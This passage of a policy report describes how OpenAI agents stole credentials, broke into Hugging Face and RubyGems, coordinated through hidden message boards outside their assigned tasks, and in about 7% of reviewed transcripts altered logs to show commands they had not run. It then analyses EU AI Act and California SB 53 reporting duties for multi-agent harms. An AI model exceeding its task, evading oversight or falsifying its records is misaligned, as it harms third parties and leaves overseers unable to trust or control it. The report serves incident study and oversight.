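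The companies could make the connection because both had the stolen credentials in their files. If the agents had only slowed a website or pushed up a price, the companies might have had no such evidence to compare, and OpenAI might have had no security alert to investigate.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In May, its agents had begun leaving notes for one another in the package store. After an alert on 27 June, staff found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought the store down. OpenAI removed some of the agents' access and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the new board appeared. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the earlier board at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have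 prompted a faster response.

Given these warnings, the incident is far from the no-fault case. Other organisations also contributed, since the test contained broken tasks and the package store had flaws that its maker did not know about. But OpenAI decided how to train the agents, how to confine them and when to resume testing. The agents that started the July board had trained during the weeks when an earlier board existed, so their training may have taught them to look for one.

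### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read by hand, so they delegated most of the reading to AI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

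In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small, but the tracing methods in the previous section assume that logs are accurate, and these agents had looked for ways to alter theirs.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published version. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to assess how well the company responded. Their work is strong evidence of what the agents did, but the account of OpenAI's decisions therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

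### If the agents had belonged to several companies

The attack would have been much harder to reconstruct if several companies had run the agents. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, an agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's servers would work but did not use it, and soon afterwards an agent used it.

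Suppose companies A, B and C had each been responsible for one of these steps. Company A could argue that its agent had only copied public information, company B that its agent had stopped before doing damage, and company C that its agent would have failed without the other two. With 1,200 agents on the board, each company could add that another agent would soon have taken the same step if its own had not.

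If the agents had belonged to three companies, investigators would also have needed transcripts from all three. OpenAI gave outsiders access but limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote, to protect its intellectual property. Three companies might each have withheld a different part of the same conversation. The agents would also have been harder to stop, because each company could have stopped only its own. OpenAI shut down its ExploitGym tests within about a day of the alert.

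If the agents had come from different developers, fault would have been easier to establish, and the incident would have involved several faulty systems rather than none. The transcripts show agents joining the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. A company whose agent did this would bear some responsibility, whatever the other companies' agents were doing.

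Agents can contribute to the same harm without being active at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the company's package store. If the earlier agents had belonged to another company, that company's test might have ended before the harm began, and the company would have had little reason to look for a connection.

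Several developers can also have similar incidents without their agents interacting. According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported that agents escaped from test environments because of a mistake by the same testing partner, Irregular. A supplier's configuration mistake is simpler to investigate than an interaction between agents, since each developer knows who ran its tests.

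### RubyGems and an attacker nobody recognised

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 11 and 12 May 2026, it received more than 2,000 unwanted packages from new accounts. Its security team called this a major malicious attack, and RubyGems closed new registrations for four days. Security companies named the campaign "GemStuffer" but could not explain its purpose, because the packages were collecting publicly available information from UK local government websites.

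Four months later, on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) connected the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 gave "oai" as their author. A detection program classified a selection of them as entirely AI-written, but it could not show whose AI had written them. The names are not conclusive either, since anyone can put "oai" in a file name.

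The stronger evidence came from a comparison with agents that had used a German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the RubyGems agents and the wiki agents had accessed 49 of the same files and used the same methods to retrieve web pages. In the blog post *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) found this similarity the most convincing point, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

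OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It told the Wall Street Journal that the agents had been assigned to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. In mid-September it was still investigating as part of a wider review of its agents' actions during training and testing.

Its description leaves out the most serious allegation. Kitts and colleagues found that some packages tried to exploit a then-unknown flaw to steal the keys that let users publish code. RubyGems found no sign in extensive reviews that anyone had obtained keys this way, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, but the researchers could not rule it out.

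They also heard from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible. Willison thought OpenAI either had not found the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face investigation, or had found it and kept quiet. If OpenAI had not found it, even a developer with all the records and a strong reason to search them can overlook what its agents have done.

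It is less clear whether interaction between agents caused the harm at RubyGems. A single upload would have been a minor nuisance, but 2,000 were enough to close registration. The agents could have had this effect without exchanging messages, just as the five sellers broke the market without coordinating. The researchers had only the packages, not the agents' reasoning, so they could not determine how much the agents had planned together. Responsibility is easier to assign, because one developer ran the agents whether or not they planned together.

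### What an open platform reveals about its agents

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes agents that communicated through a German wiki. They had a timed research task and were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post about 18,000 messages, mostly on DSE wiki, which had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years. There they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. The researchers think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

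The wiki kept almost all its edit history, so outsiders could reconstruct most of the exchange. But they could not see the instructions or private reasoning behind the posts, and they identified OpenAI partly because the agents had named it. The activity dropped sharply a day later, apparently because OpenAI employees had discovered it too.

Investigators would face similar gaps on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents belonging to many people can post and reply to one another. They would also have to allow for people posing as agents. If one agent there passed a misleading document to another, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*, the two might run on different developers' models, and their owners might not know about the exchange. An investigator would first have to find out which models the agents ran on, because if both used the same one, the case would still involve only one developer.

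### What incident databases record

Entries in AI incident databases do not always correspond to separate events. The AI Incident Database records thousands of wiki edits by many agents as a single entry, *Incident 1668*. The description mentions coordination and shared answers but does not give the number of agents. This is reasonable for a catalogue of news, but a count of entries would give an incident involving many agents the same weight as one involving a single faulty chatbot.

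The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least three entries about the wiki incident, all with AI-generated summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), published the same day, places them in May 2023. Both dates are wrong, since the agents used the wiki in 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face, although the researchers who studied the wiki believe that different groups of agents were responsible.

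Counts like these are not a reliable measure of how often agents from different developers cause harm together. To find out, a researcher would have to trace the original evidence for each entry and work out how many systems were involved, who built them and whether they affected one another.

### Rare harms or missing records

None of the three incidents traced to OpenAI's agents is a case of systems from different developers causing harm while each behaves acceptably. Such cases may be rare so far. The Hugging Face attack arose from unusual conditions, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, given them a shared service and set some of them impossible tasks. Agents from rival companies may seldom interact in such numbers or for days at a time.

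These harms may also occur without anyone recording them. Companies often decide for themselves what to disclose, and a California official said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold in the state's reporting law. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found more sites that agents had used. But a search for names containing "oai", or for behavior already known from OpenAI's agents, will mostly find more of OpenAI's agents. It could easily miss an interaction between systems from two other developers.

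An empty record is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose ten such incidents had occurred, each with the same independent chance of being publicly recorded. The probability that none would appear is about 0.1% if that chance is one in two, and about 60% if it is one in twenty. Nobody knows the real chance, but the RubyGems attack suggests it is low. Security companies studied that attack as it happened, and the agents had put their developer's initials on hundreds of packages, yet four months passed before anyone publicly connected it to OpenAI. Acceptable agents would probably leave fewer clues, and their victims might not realise there was anything to investigate.

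## Whom the reporting laws would oblige to disclose

Suppose forty firms in the European Union and California each run one AI agent to trade shares and bonds. Four developers supply the underlying models, each to ten firms. A small fall in prices leads a few agents to sell, other agents react to those sales, and within ten minutes investors lose $2 billion. Every agent followed its instructions, and nobody can yet tell which agents contributed most to the losses.

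In a second version of this invented case, the forty agents buy fresh food for supermarkets. They cancel orders in response to one another's cancellations, and $2 billion worth of food rots. Some reporting rules treat financial losses differently from damaged goods, so who must disclose can differ between the two versions.

Forty-four companies had a part in the harm. A law obliges any one of them to report only if the law covers that company, its kind of system, the way the system contributed and the kind of damage. The company must also realise that it was involved.

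### Providers and high-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

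A firm that builds a trading agent on someone else's model and runs it is therefore both the agent's provider and its deployer. The company that trained the model is the model's provider but not the agent's. Article 73 would thus apply to the forty firms, or to whoever sold them finished agents, before it applied to any of the four developers.

To count as an AI system under the Act, a machine must infer from its input how to produce an output. An agent that runs on a language model easily meets this requirement. The 9% rule that the big seller used in 2010 probably does not, because people wrote the whole rule in advance. The Act therefore might not apply to a repeat of the 2010 crash with the original programs.

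A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, or if it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act. According to the National Law Review's summary, those purposes include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They do not include trading shares or ordering food, so none of the forty agents is high-risk in either version, and Article 73 requires no report from anyone, however large the loss.

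In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Mila institute in Quebec, Nugteren points out that many AI agents fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, and that when these agents interact, they can create a collective risk that no provider has to assess. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, linked components count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, explains that this stops a company from escaping the rules by splitting its system into harmless-looking parts. It does not help with agents under separate control, such as forty rival traders, because they have no joint purpose, high-risk or otherwise.

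The rest of Article 73 still matters for other cases. The Commission can add purposes to the list, and some interacting agents, such as those that help run an electricity grid, will already be high-risk.

### Which European duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed duties for high-risk systems listed in the annex from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Most summaries stress these delays, so a reader could easily conclude that incident reporting was postponed too.

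Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* instead gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 began to apply. A second entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the same date for AI in regulated products. The recitals of the Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, support this reading because they say the new dates concern Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter.

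But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and a company could argue that it can't be the provider of a high-risk system before those rules apply. The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is in Section 3, so it has not started either. Article 73 is probably in force formally but has little to apply to until December 2027. A court could disagree, and a cautious provider would report in the meantime.

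The Commission also missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for guidance on how to comply. It opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September 2025. By late July 2026 it had not published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The draft is therefore the best evidence of how the Commission understands Article 73, but it could still change.

### Incidents without a malfunction

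The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If the forty agents were high-risk, the firms could first deny that any of them had an incident or a malfunction. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or as documented, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in its performance. An agent that followed its instructions when it sold fits neither definition.

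The draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, which helps somewhat because nobody expected the crash. But a firm could reply that its own agent behaved as expected and that only the combined result was surprising. The OECD's definition, which the draft quotes in a footnote, avoids this problem because it covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems" leads to harm. An investigator would not have to find anything wrong with a particular agent. The Commission wants to align with the OECD where possible, but the Act's wording is narrower.

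### A but-for test for the harm "in its concrete form"

Under the draft guidance's but-for test, an incident caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The words "in its concrete form" make a large difference when many agents contribute to the harm.

Suppose investors would have lost $1.96 billion instead of $2 billion without one of the agents. If the harm is a market crash, that agent did not cause it, because the market would have crashed anyway. If the harm in its concrete form is a loss of exactly $2 billion, the agent did cause it, and the same may be true of the other 39 agents. Whether no firm or every firm meets the test therefore depends on how precisely officials describe the harm, and the draft does not settle how precise they should be.

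The draft's examples don't help, because each describes a single system making a single kind of mistake. In one, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on it. In another, a recruitment system rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. The causation is indirect only because a person acts on the wrong output before anyone is harmed. None of the examples involves several correct outputs that together cause harm.

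### Market losses as damage to property

Of the four kinds of harm, serious harm to property fits the invented case best. The draft treats damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. Officials should consider whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods and related operations.

These criteria seem to be written for physical objects, and it is unclear whether a purely financial loss counts. Rotten food clearly qualifies. If an investor buys a share for €100 and sells it in a panic for €80, the share has lost far more than 5% of its value, but it is undamaged and may be worth €100 again by evening, even though the investor's loss is permanent.

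The firms' actions would probably not count as disrupting critical infrastructure either, because the draft requires the disruption to be irreversible. Its examples include destroyed equipment that takes years to replace and financial records that nobody can restore. A ten-minute market closure falls well short of that. Even the Iberian blackout of 2025 might not qualify, since operators restored power in 16 hours, although any deaths would have made it reportable under another heading.

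### Exceptions for finance and energy

For some high-risk systems, Article 73 also requires reports only about fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider. The draft applies this exception to financial firms, which must report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and to infrastructure such as electricity, gas and water.

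If an AI system cut off power mainly to poor districts during a shortage, the draft would treat this as a reportable incident because of the discrimination. If the same system contributed to a nationwide blackout, the report would go to infrastructure authorities instead. This can look odd, though it makes sense if the other report contains the same information. However, the infrastructure laws were not written with interacting agents in mind, and one of them, NIS2, defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. When a trading agent works as instructed, there may be no computer incident of any kind, so a firm might have nothing to report under DORA either.

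The draft also appears to contradict itself. One passage treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too, but a later one limits reports about the same infrastructure to those concerning fundamental rights. The Act exempts providers that are subject to an equivalent reporting duty, which may not include a software company that only sells a system to a power company.

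### Fifteen days from becoming aware

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

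Fifteen days is short but not unreasonable, since US officials needed only twelve to identify the big seller in the 2010 crash. But the officials had an exchange's records of every account, and each of the forty firms has only its own. Within minutes, each firm would know that the market had crashed and that its agents had been selling, but not what the other 39 firms had done.

The reporting deadline starts to run when a company becomes aware of a serious incident, and a market crash counts as one under the Act only if an AI system led to it. So the deadline may never start for a firm that never suspects its own agent. Such ignorance can be honest, as Citigroup's confusion about its own sales in 2022 showed.

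Once a provider has reported, it must investigate without delay. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes without first telling the authorities. The draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. This rule would protect useful evidence in the forty-firm case, but only in firms that had reported.

### The duty on model developers

Article 55 of the Act is the European rule most likely to cover the four developers. It applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the largest ones, whether or not a customer uses the model for a high-risk purpose. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report relevant information without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, according to the National Law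 Review.

The meaning of "serious incident" is less clear for models, because the Act defines the term only for AI systems. For models, the draft guidance refers developers to separate Commission guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can follow to show compliance. The Commission also issued a reporting template for model developers in November 2025. Nugteren reports that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate, so a developer that follows it could hardly claim that interactions with other agents are outside its responsibility.

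A developer might still not connect its model with the crash, because it does not see the orders that the ten firms' agents place. After a widely reported crash, the developer could search those ten customers' requests from the ten minutes in question, and the duty to "keep track" of incidents suggests that it should try. Four developers would have good reason to report in the food version, but in the trading version they could argue that financial losses are not harm to property and that no model had an incident.

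### Criticism of the one-system assumption

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argued that the draft guidance assumes each incident comes from one system and one occurrence. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had made the same case in the Commission's consultation. The three want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems, and that several small events can add up to a serious one. They also object that users, researchers and whistleblowers have no structured way to report.

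The examples in the Commission's draft guidance support the paper's main point, but the paper's own examples show that better guidance would not be enough. These are the German fuel stations, the 2010 crash and simulated agents that overfish a lake. Setting fuel prices is not a high-risk purpose, and a slightly higher petrol price is not obviously one of the four kinds of harm. Most of the programs in the 2010 crash were probably not AI systems as the Act defines them. Adding a paragraph about interactions to the guidance would make none of these cases reportable, because the guidance can interpret Article 73 but can't extend it to other systems.

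In a fourth example, a state-linked group used Anthropic's model Claude for a cyberattack by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. The attack shows how one harm can consist of many events, but it is weaker evidence about harms without a culprit, because one group planned it and one developer built the model.

The objection about causation has good answers. "Indirectly" is a broad word, and a provider must report once a link is reasonably likely, even if it is unproven. A firm whose agent sold heavily throughout the ten minutes would find it hard to call a link unlikely. The Act also addresses interaction between systems. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and Nugteren notes that Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse such interactions after their systems go on sale. If the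 forty agents had been high-risk, the causal wording would probably have been a smaller obstacle than the need for an incident or a malfunction.

### Split visibility and separate reports

Nugteren accepts that the Act deals with interactions but thinks it assumes too much about what each provider can see. A provider analyses the interactions its own system encounters and has no mechanism for sharing the results with others. When several systems cause harm together, each provider reports what is in its own logs, and the interaction between the systems may go unreported.

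She also writes that developers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. If the forty agents were high-risk and their owners were spread over ten countries, ten national authorities could receive forty reports in total and the AI Office four more, each describing the same ten minutes from a different position.

Two rules reduce this problem. First, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission, which contains the AI Office, of any serious incident, so it should learn of all forty reports. Second, under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider built the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It will receive serious incident reports for the systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The forty firms did not build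 the models, however, so their reports would still go to national authorities.

Once the reports were in one place, someone would still have to put forty sets of records in order and work out which agents had reacted to which before they could explain the crash. Even the best methods for tracing a failure to one agent start from a complete log, which nobody has here.

Nugteren does not think the AI Act should cover every harm of this kind, because competition law may suit collusion better, and energy, health care and finance may need their own rules. This is a strong reply in the trading version of the case, since financial regulators can already demand account records and did so in 2010 without any AI law. It is weaker for the supermarkets, because competition authorities could step in if the agents had colluded, but these agents only cancelled orders. No regulator is likely to hold a record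 of who cancelled what and when.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts the duty to report on frontier developers. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

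The law would cover the four developers if their models are large enough, but not the forty firms, because they only use the models. Article 73, by contrast, puts the duty to report on the firms first.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone gains access to a model's weights and the other after a loss of control over the model. The third is a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", the only category that could include a purely economic disaster.

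The model must "materially contribute" to the harm. This standard suits harms with many contributors better than the but-for test in the European draft, because a contribution can be material even if the others would have been enough to cause the harm. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. An agent that placed a fortieth of the orders might or might not meet this standard, but the ten agents that ran on one developer's model probably would together.

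The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Lost equity value does not count toward the $1 billion. If a $2 billion loss were made up of $1.4 billion in shares and $0.6 billion in bonds, only the $0.6 billion could count, and the case would fall below the threshold. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, this exclusion was among the amendments that narrowed the bill. It excludes most of the damage in an event like the flash crash. The food version still meets the threshold because the goods themselves are lost.

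Finally, the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Agents that followed their instructions did none of these, so neither version of the case is reportable, even with $2 billion of spoiled food. The kind of market manipulation Sarao admitted is not on the list either, unless a prosecutor could present it as theft by false pretences.

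The conduct requirement almost by definition excludes cases where no single model is at fault. Lawmakers were worried about dangerous models, so they described dangerous behaviour. That description does not cover behaviour that is harmless on its own but causes harm in combination with other systems.

### What a California report would contain

Even a required report would be brief. The reporting form has to cover the date, why the event qualifies, whether the developer was using the model internally, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It has no required entry for other companies' models. Reports under SB 53 go to the state and are exempt from its public records law. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual summaries that start in 2027.

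Penalties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They can't exceed $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For four large developers, $1 million is a modest sum compared with the publicity and lawsuits that a report might bring.

In California, members of the public can use the same reporting system as developers, according to the codified text published by Counsel Stack. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors found no such option in Europe. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. A supermarket or an investor could therefore alert the state to its losses, but would have to explain why the losses amounted to a critical safety incident.

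US law outside California adds little for now. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and there is no comprehensive federal AI law. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

### The verdict on the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had an early test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He also said the state knew of this incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta because the companies had voluntarily made them public. The hearing transcript appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

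Snow did not explain his reasoning in detail, but the result is easy to understand because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both forbidden conduct and large-scale harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control, so their conduct fits the law well. But nobody has alleged that they injured more than 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. The food version of the forty-firm case involves ample harm but no forbidden conduct.

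Whether the deception clause applies is more debatable, since it has no minimum number of victims. It requires a model to deceive its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified their logs to include commands they had not run. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, which is not obviously the same as testing whether they would falsify records. Snow spoke before the outside investigators published the finding about the logs in late August, so his verdict does not show how the office would judge it.

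The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but Snow told the hearing that his office was still evaluating whether the threshold is in the right place. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that OpenAI's promised account of the attack would probably be more useful than a report under SB 53, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

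State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, but Mission Local reports that they have called for strengthening SB 53 since the attack. A lower damage threshold would cover more attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not affect the forty firms unless lawmakers also changed the list of forbidden conduct.

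Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 was meant to evolve. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That review does not cover what counts as a critical safety incident.

European law might not have required a report on the attack either. The AI Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The others ran on a commercial model, so it is debatable whether the exemption would cover the attack.

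### The forty-firm case under each rule

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | providers of AI systems, here mostly the forty firms | the four developers, if their models pose a systemic risk | the four developers, if their models are large enough |
| Which systems | high-risk only, so neither trading nor food-buying agents | the model, whatever its use | the frontier model, whatever its use |
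| Causal link | "directly or indirectly"; a reasonable likelihood is enough | less clear, because the Act defines a serious incident only for systems | "materially contribute" |
| Is $2 billion of trading losses enough? | doubtful | doubtful | only if over $1 billion is not in shares |
| Is $2 billion of rotten food enough? | yes | probably | yes |
| Must something have gone wrong? | an incident or a malfunction | probably an incident of some kind | weapons help, a cyberattack or listed crime, or escape from control |
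| Who would know | each firm knows its own agent's orders | each developer knows what ten firms asked its model | the same |
| Deadline | usually 15 days from becoming aware | without undue delay | 15 days from discovery |
| In force in October 2026? | formally, but perhaps with nothing to apply to | yes | yes |
| Duty to report the trading crash | none | arguable, but weak | none |
| Duty to report the food losses | none | arguable | none |

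## Records and inquiries that do not need a culprit

If forty trading agents together caused a crash, the reporting laws would probably not require anyone to disclose it, because those laws cover high-risk purposes, malfunctions and forbidden conduct. After 2010, US financial regulators instead required exchanges and brokers to report every order routinely, so an investigator can consult the record without first suspecting anyone. Researchers have proposed similar records for AI agents, as well as inquiries that several companies would have to join.

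### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2010 US regulators had to piece together the day's share trading from separate sources. One source, a system brokers used to answer official requests for data, covered only completed trades, not orders that brokers had changed, cancelled or sent elsewhere. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single record called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

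The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the consolidated audit trail works. Exchanges and brokers report each event in the life of an order, from its arrival to its execution or cancellation. Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second broker, who sells 6,000 shares on an exchange before the fund cancels the rest. Each firm reports its part under its own order number. The central system matches the order numbers at each handoff between firms, links the reports into a chain and gives the chain one identifier. A separate code for each customer lets regulators follow that customer's trading across several brokers.

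Both the sender and the receiver report each handover, so a missing or altered report should show up as a break in the chain. Double reporting would also be useful for AI agents, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own logs.

The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The system covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would not include the 75,000 E-Mini contracts central to the official account. Investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine its data with the futures exchange's records.

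### Costs, lawsuits and customers' names

In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025, partly because of the volume of data. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

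The industry has fought over who should pay for the consolidated audit trail. According to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, exchanges often passed their share on to brokers, and the trading firm Citadel Securities won a lawsuit over the funding in 2025. In March 2026, the SEC approved a new formula that split the fees into equal thirds among buyers' brokers, sellers' brokers, and the exchanges and FINRA. Opponents challenged the formula in court within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the system.

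Other critics objected to the collection of investors' personal details. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that trade groups complained of "Orwellian" threats to privacy. The SEC gradually gave way, dropping social security numbers in 2020, the names and addresses of American individuals in 2025, and the remaining personal details in January 2026. The customer codes remain, so regulators can still see that one customer sold through five brokers, but they must ask a broker who the customer is.

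In November the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the system itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as before. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In April the SEC had been asking whether it should abolish the system. By November it had concluded that it still needed the system, and it blamed many of the difficulties on control by 29 separate owners, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

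### What the audit trail has been used for

No published inquiry into a market-wide event seems to show that CAT data shortened the inquiry or settled its outcome. The known uses are more conventional. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC cited CAT data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of a client's large order). The records help show who traded first, but a front-running case has a suspect from the start.

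This is weak evidence against the system, which has been complete only since 2024 and may not have faced a comparable crash. It would probably have saved the 2010 investigators much of the work of collecting and ordering share data. It would not have shown them why firms' systems stopped trading, which they learned from interviews. It would not have ended the later dispute either, because the researchers who re-examined the E-Mini already had nearly complete records, and these settled some facts but not which of them mattered most.

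The Consolidated Audit Trail is a useful precedent for AI agents, but also a warning about delay. It was slow to arrive even though one regulator already had authority over the exchanges and brokers, and the whole industry used similar kinds of orders. No single regulator has authority over agents that buy food, answer e-mail and write code, and their actions differ in kind.

### Identifiers for AI agents

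An investigator who does not know whose agents took part cannot ask for their logs. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose a remedy called "identity binding", which authenticates the identity of a person or company and then links it to a particular agent or its actions. An agent making internet phone calls could attach its controller's identity to each call. A related tool, the agent ID, would hold information about one running copy of an agent. Certification would add assurance about how that copy behaves.

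Authentication is what distinguishes these identifiers from the letters "oai" in the names of the RubyGems packages, which anyone could have typed.

If all forty trading agents had authenticated identifiers, officials could list the forty firms on the day of the crash. To find the four developers as well, they would need each identifier to include the model the agent ran on. California's law places its duty on developers, so an identifier that showed only the deployer would omit the most relevant company.

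Delegation complicates this. A supermarket's agent might pass an order to a logistics company's agent, which hires a third company's agent to find a lorry. The third agent's identifier would need to show who runs it and whom it is acting for. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard yet covers the whole delegation process.

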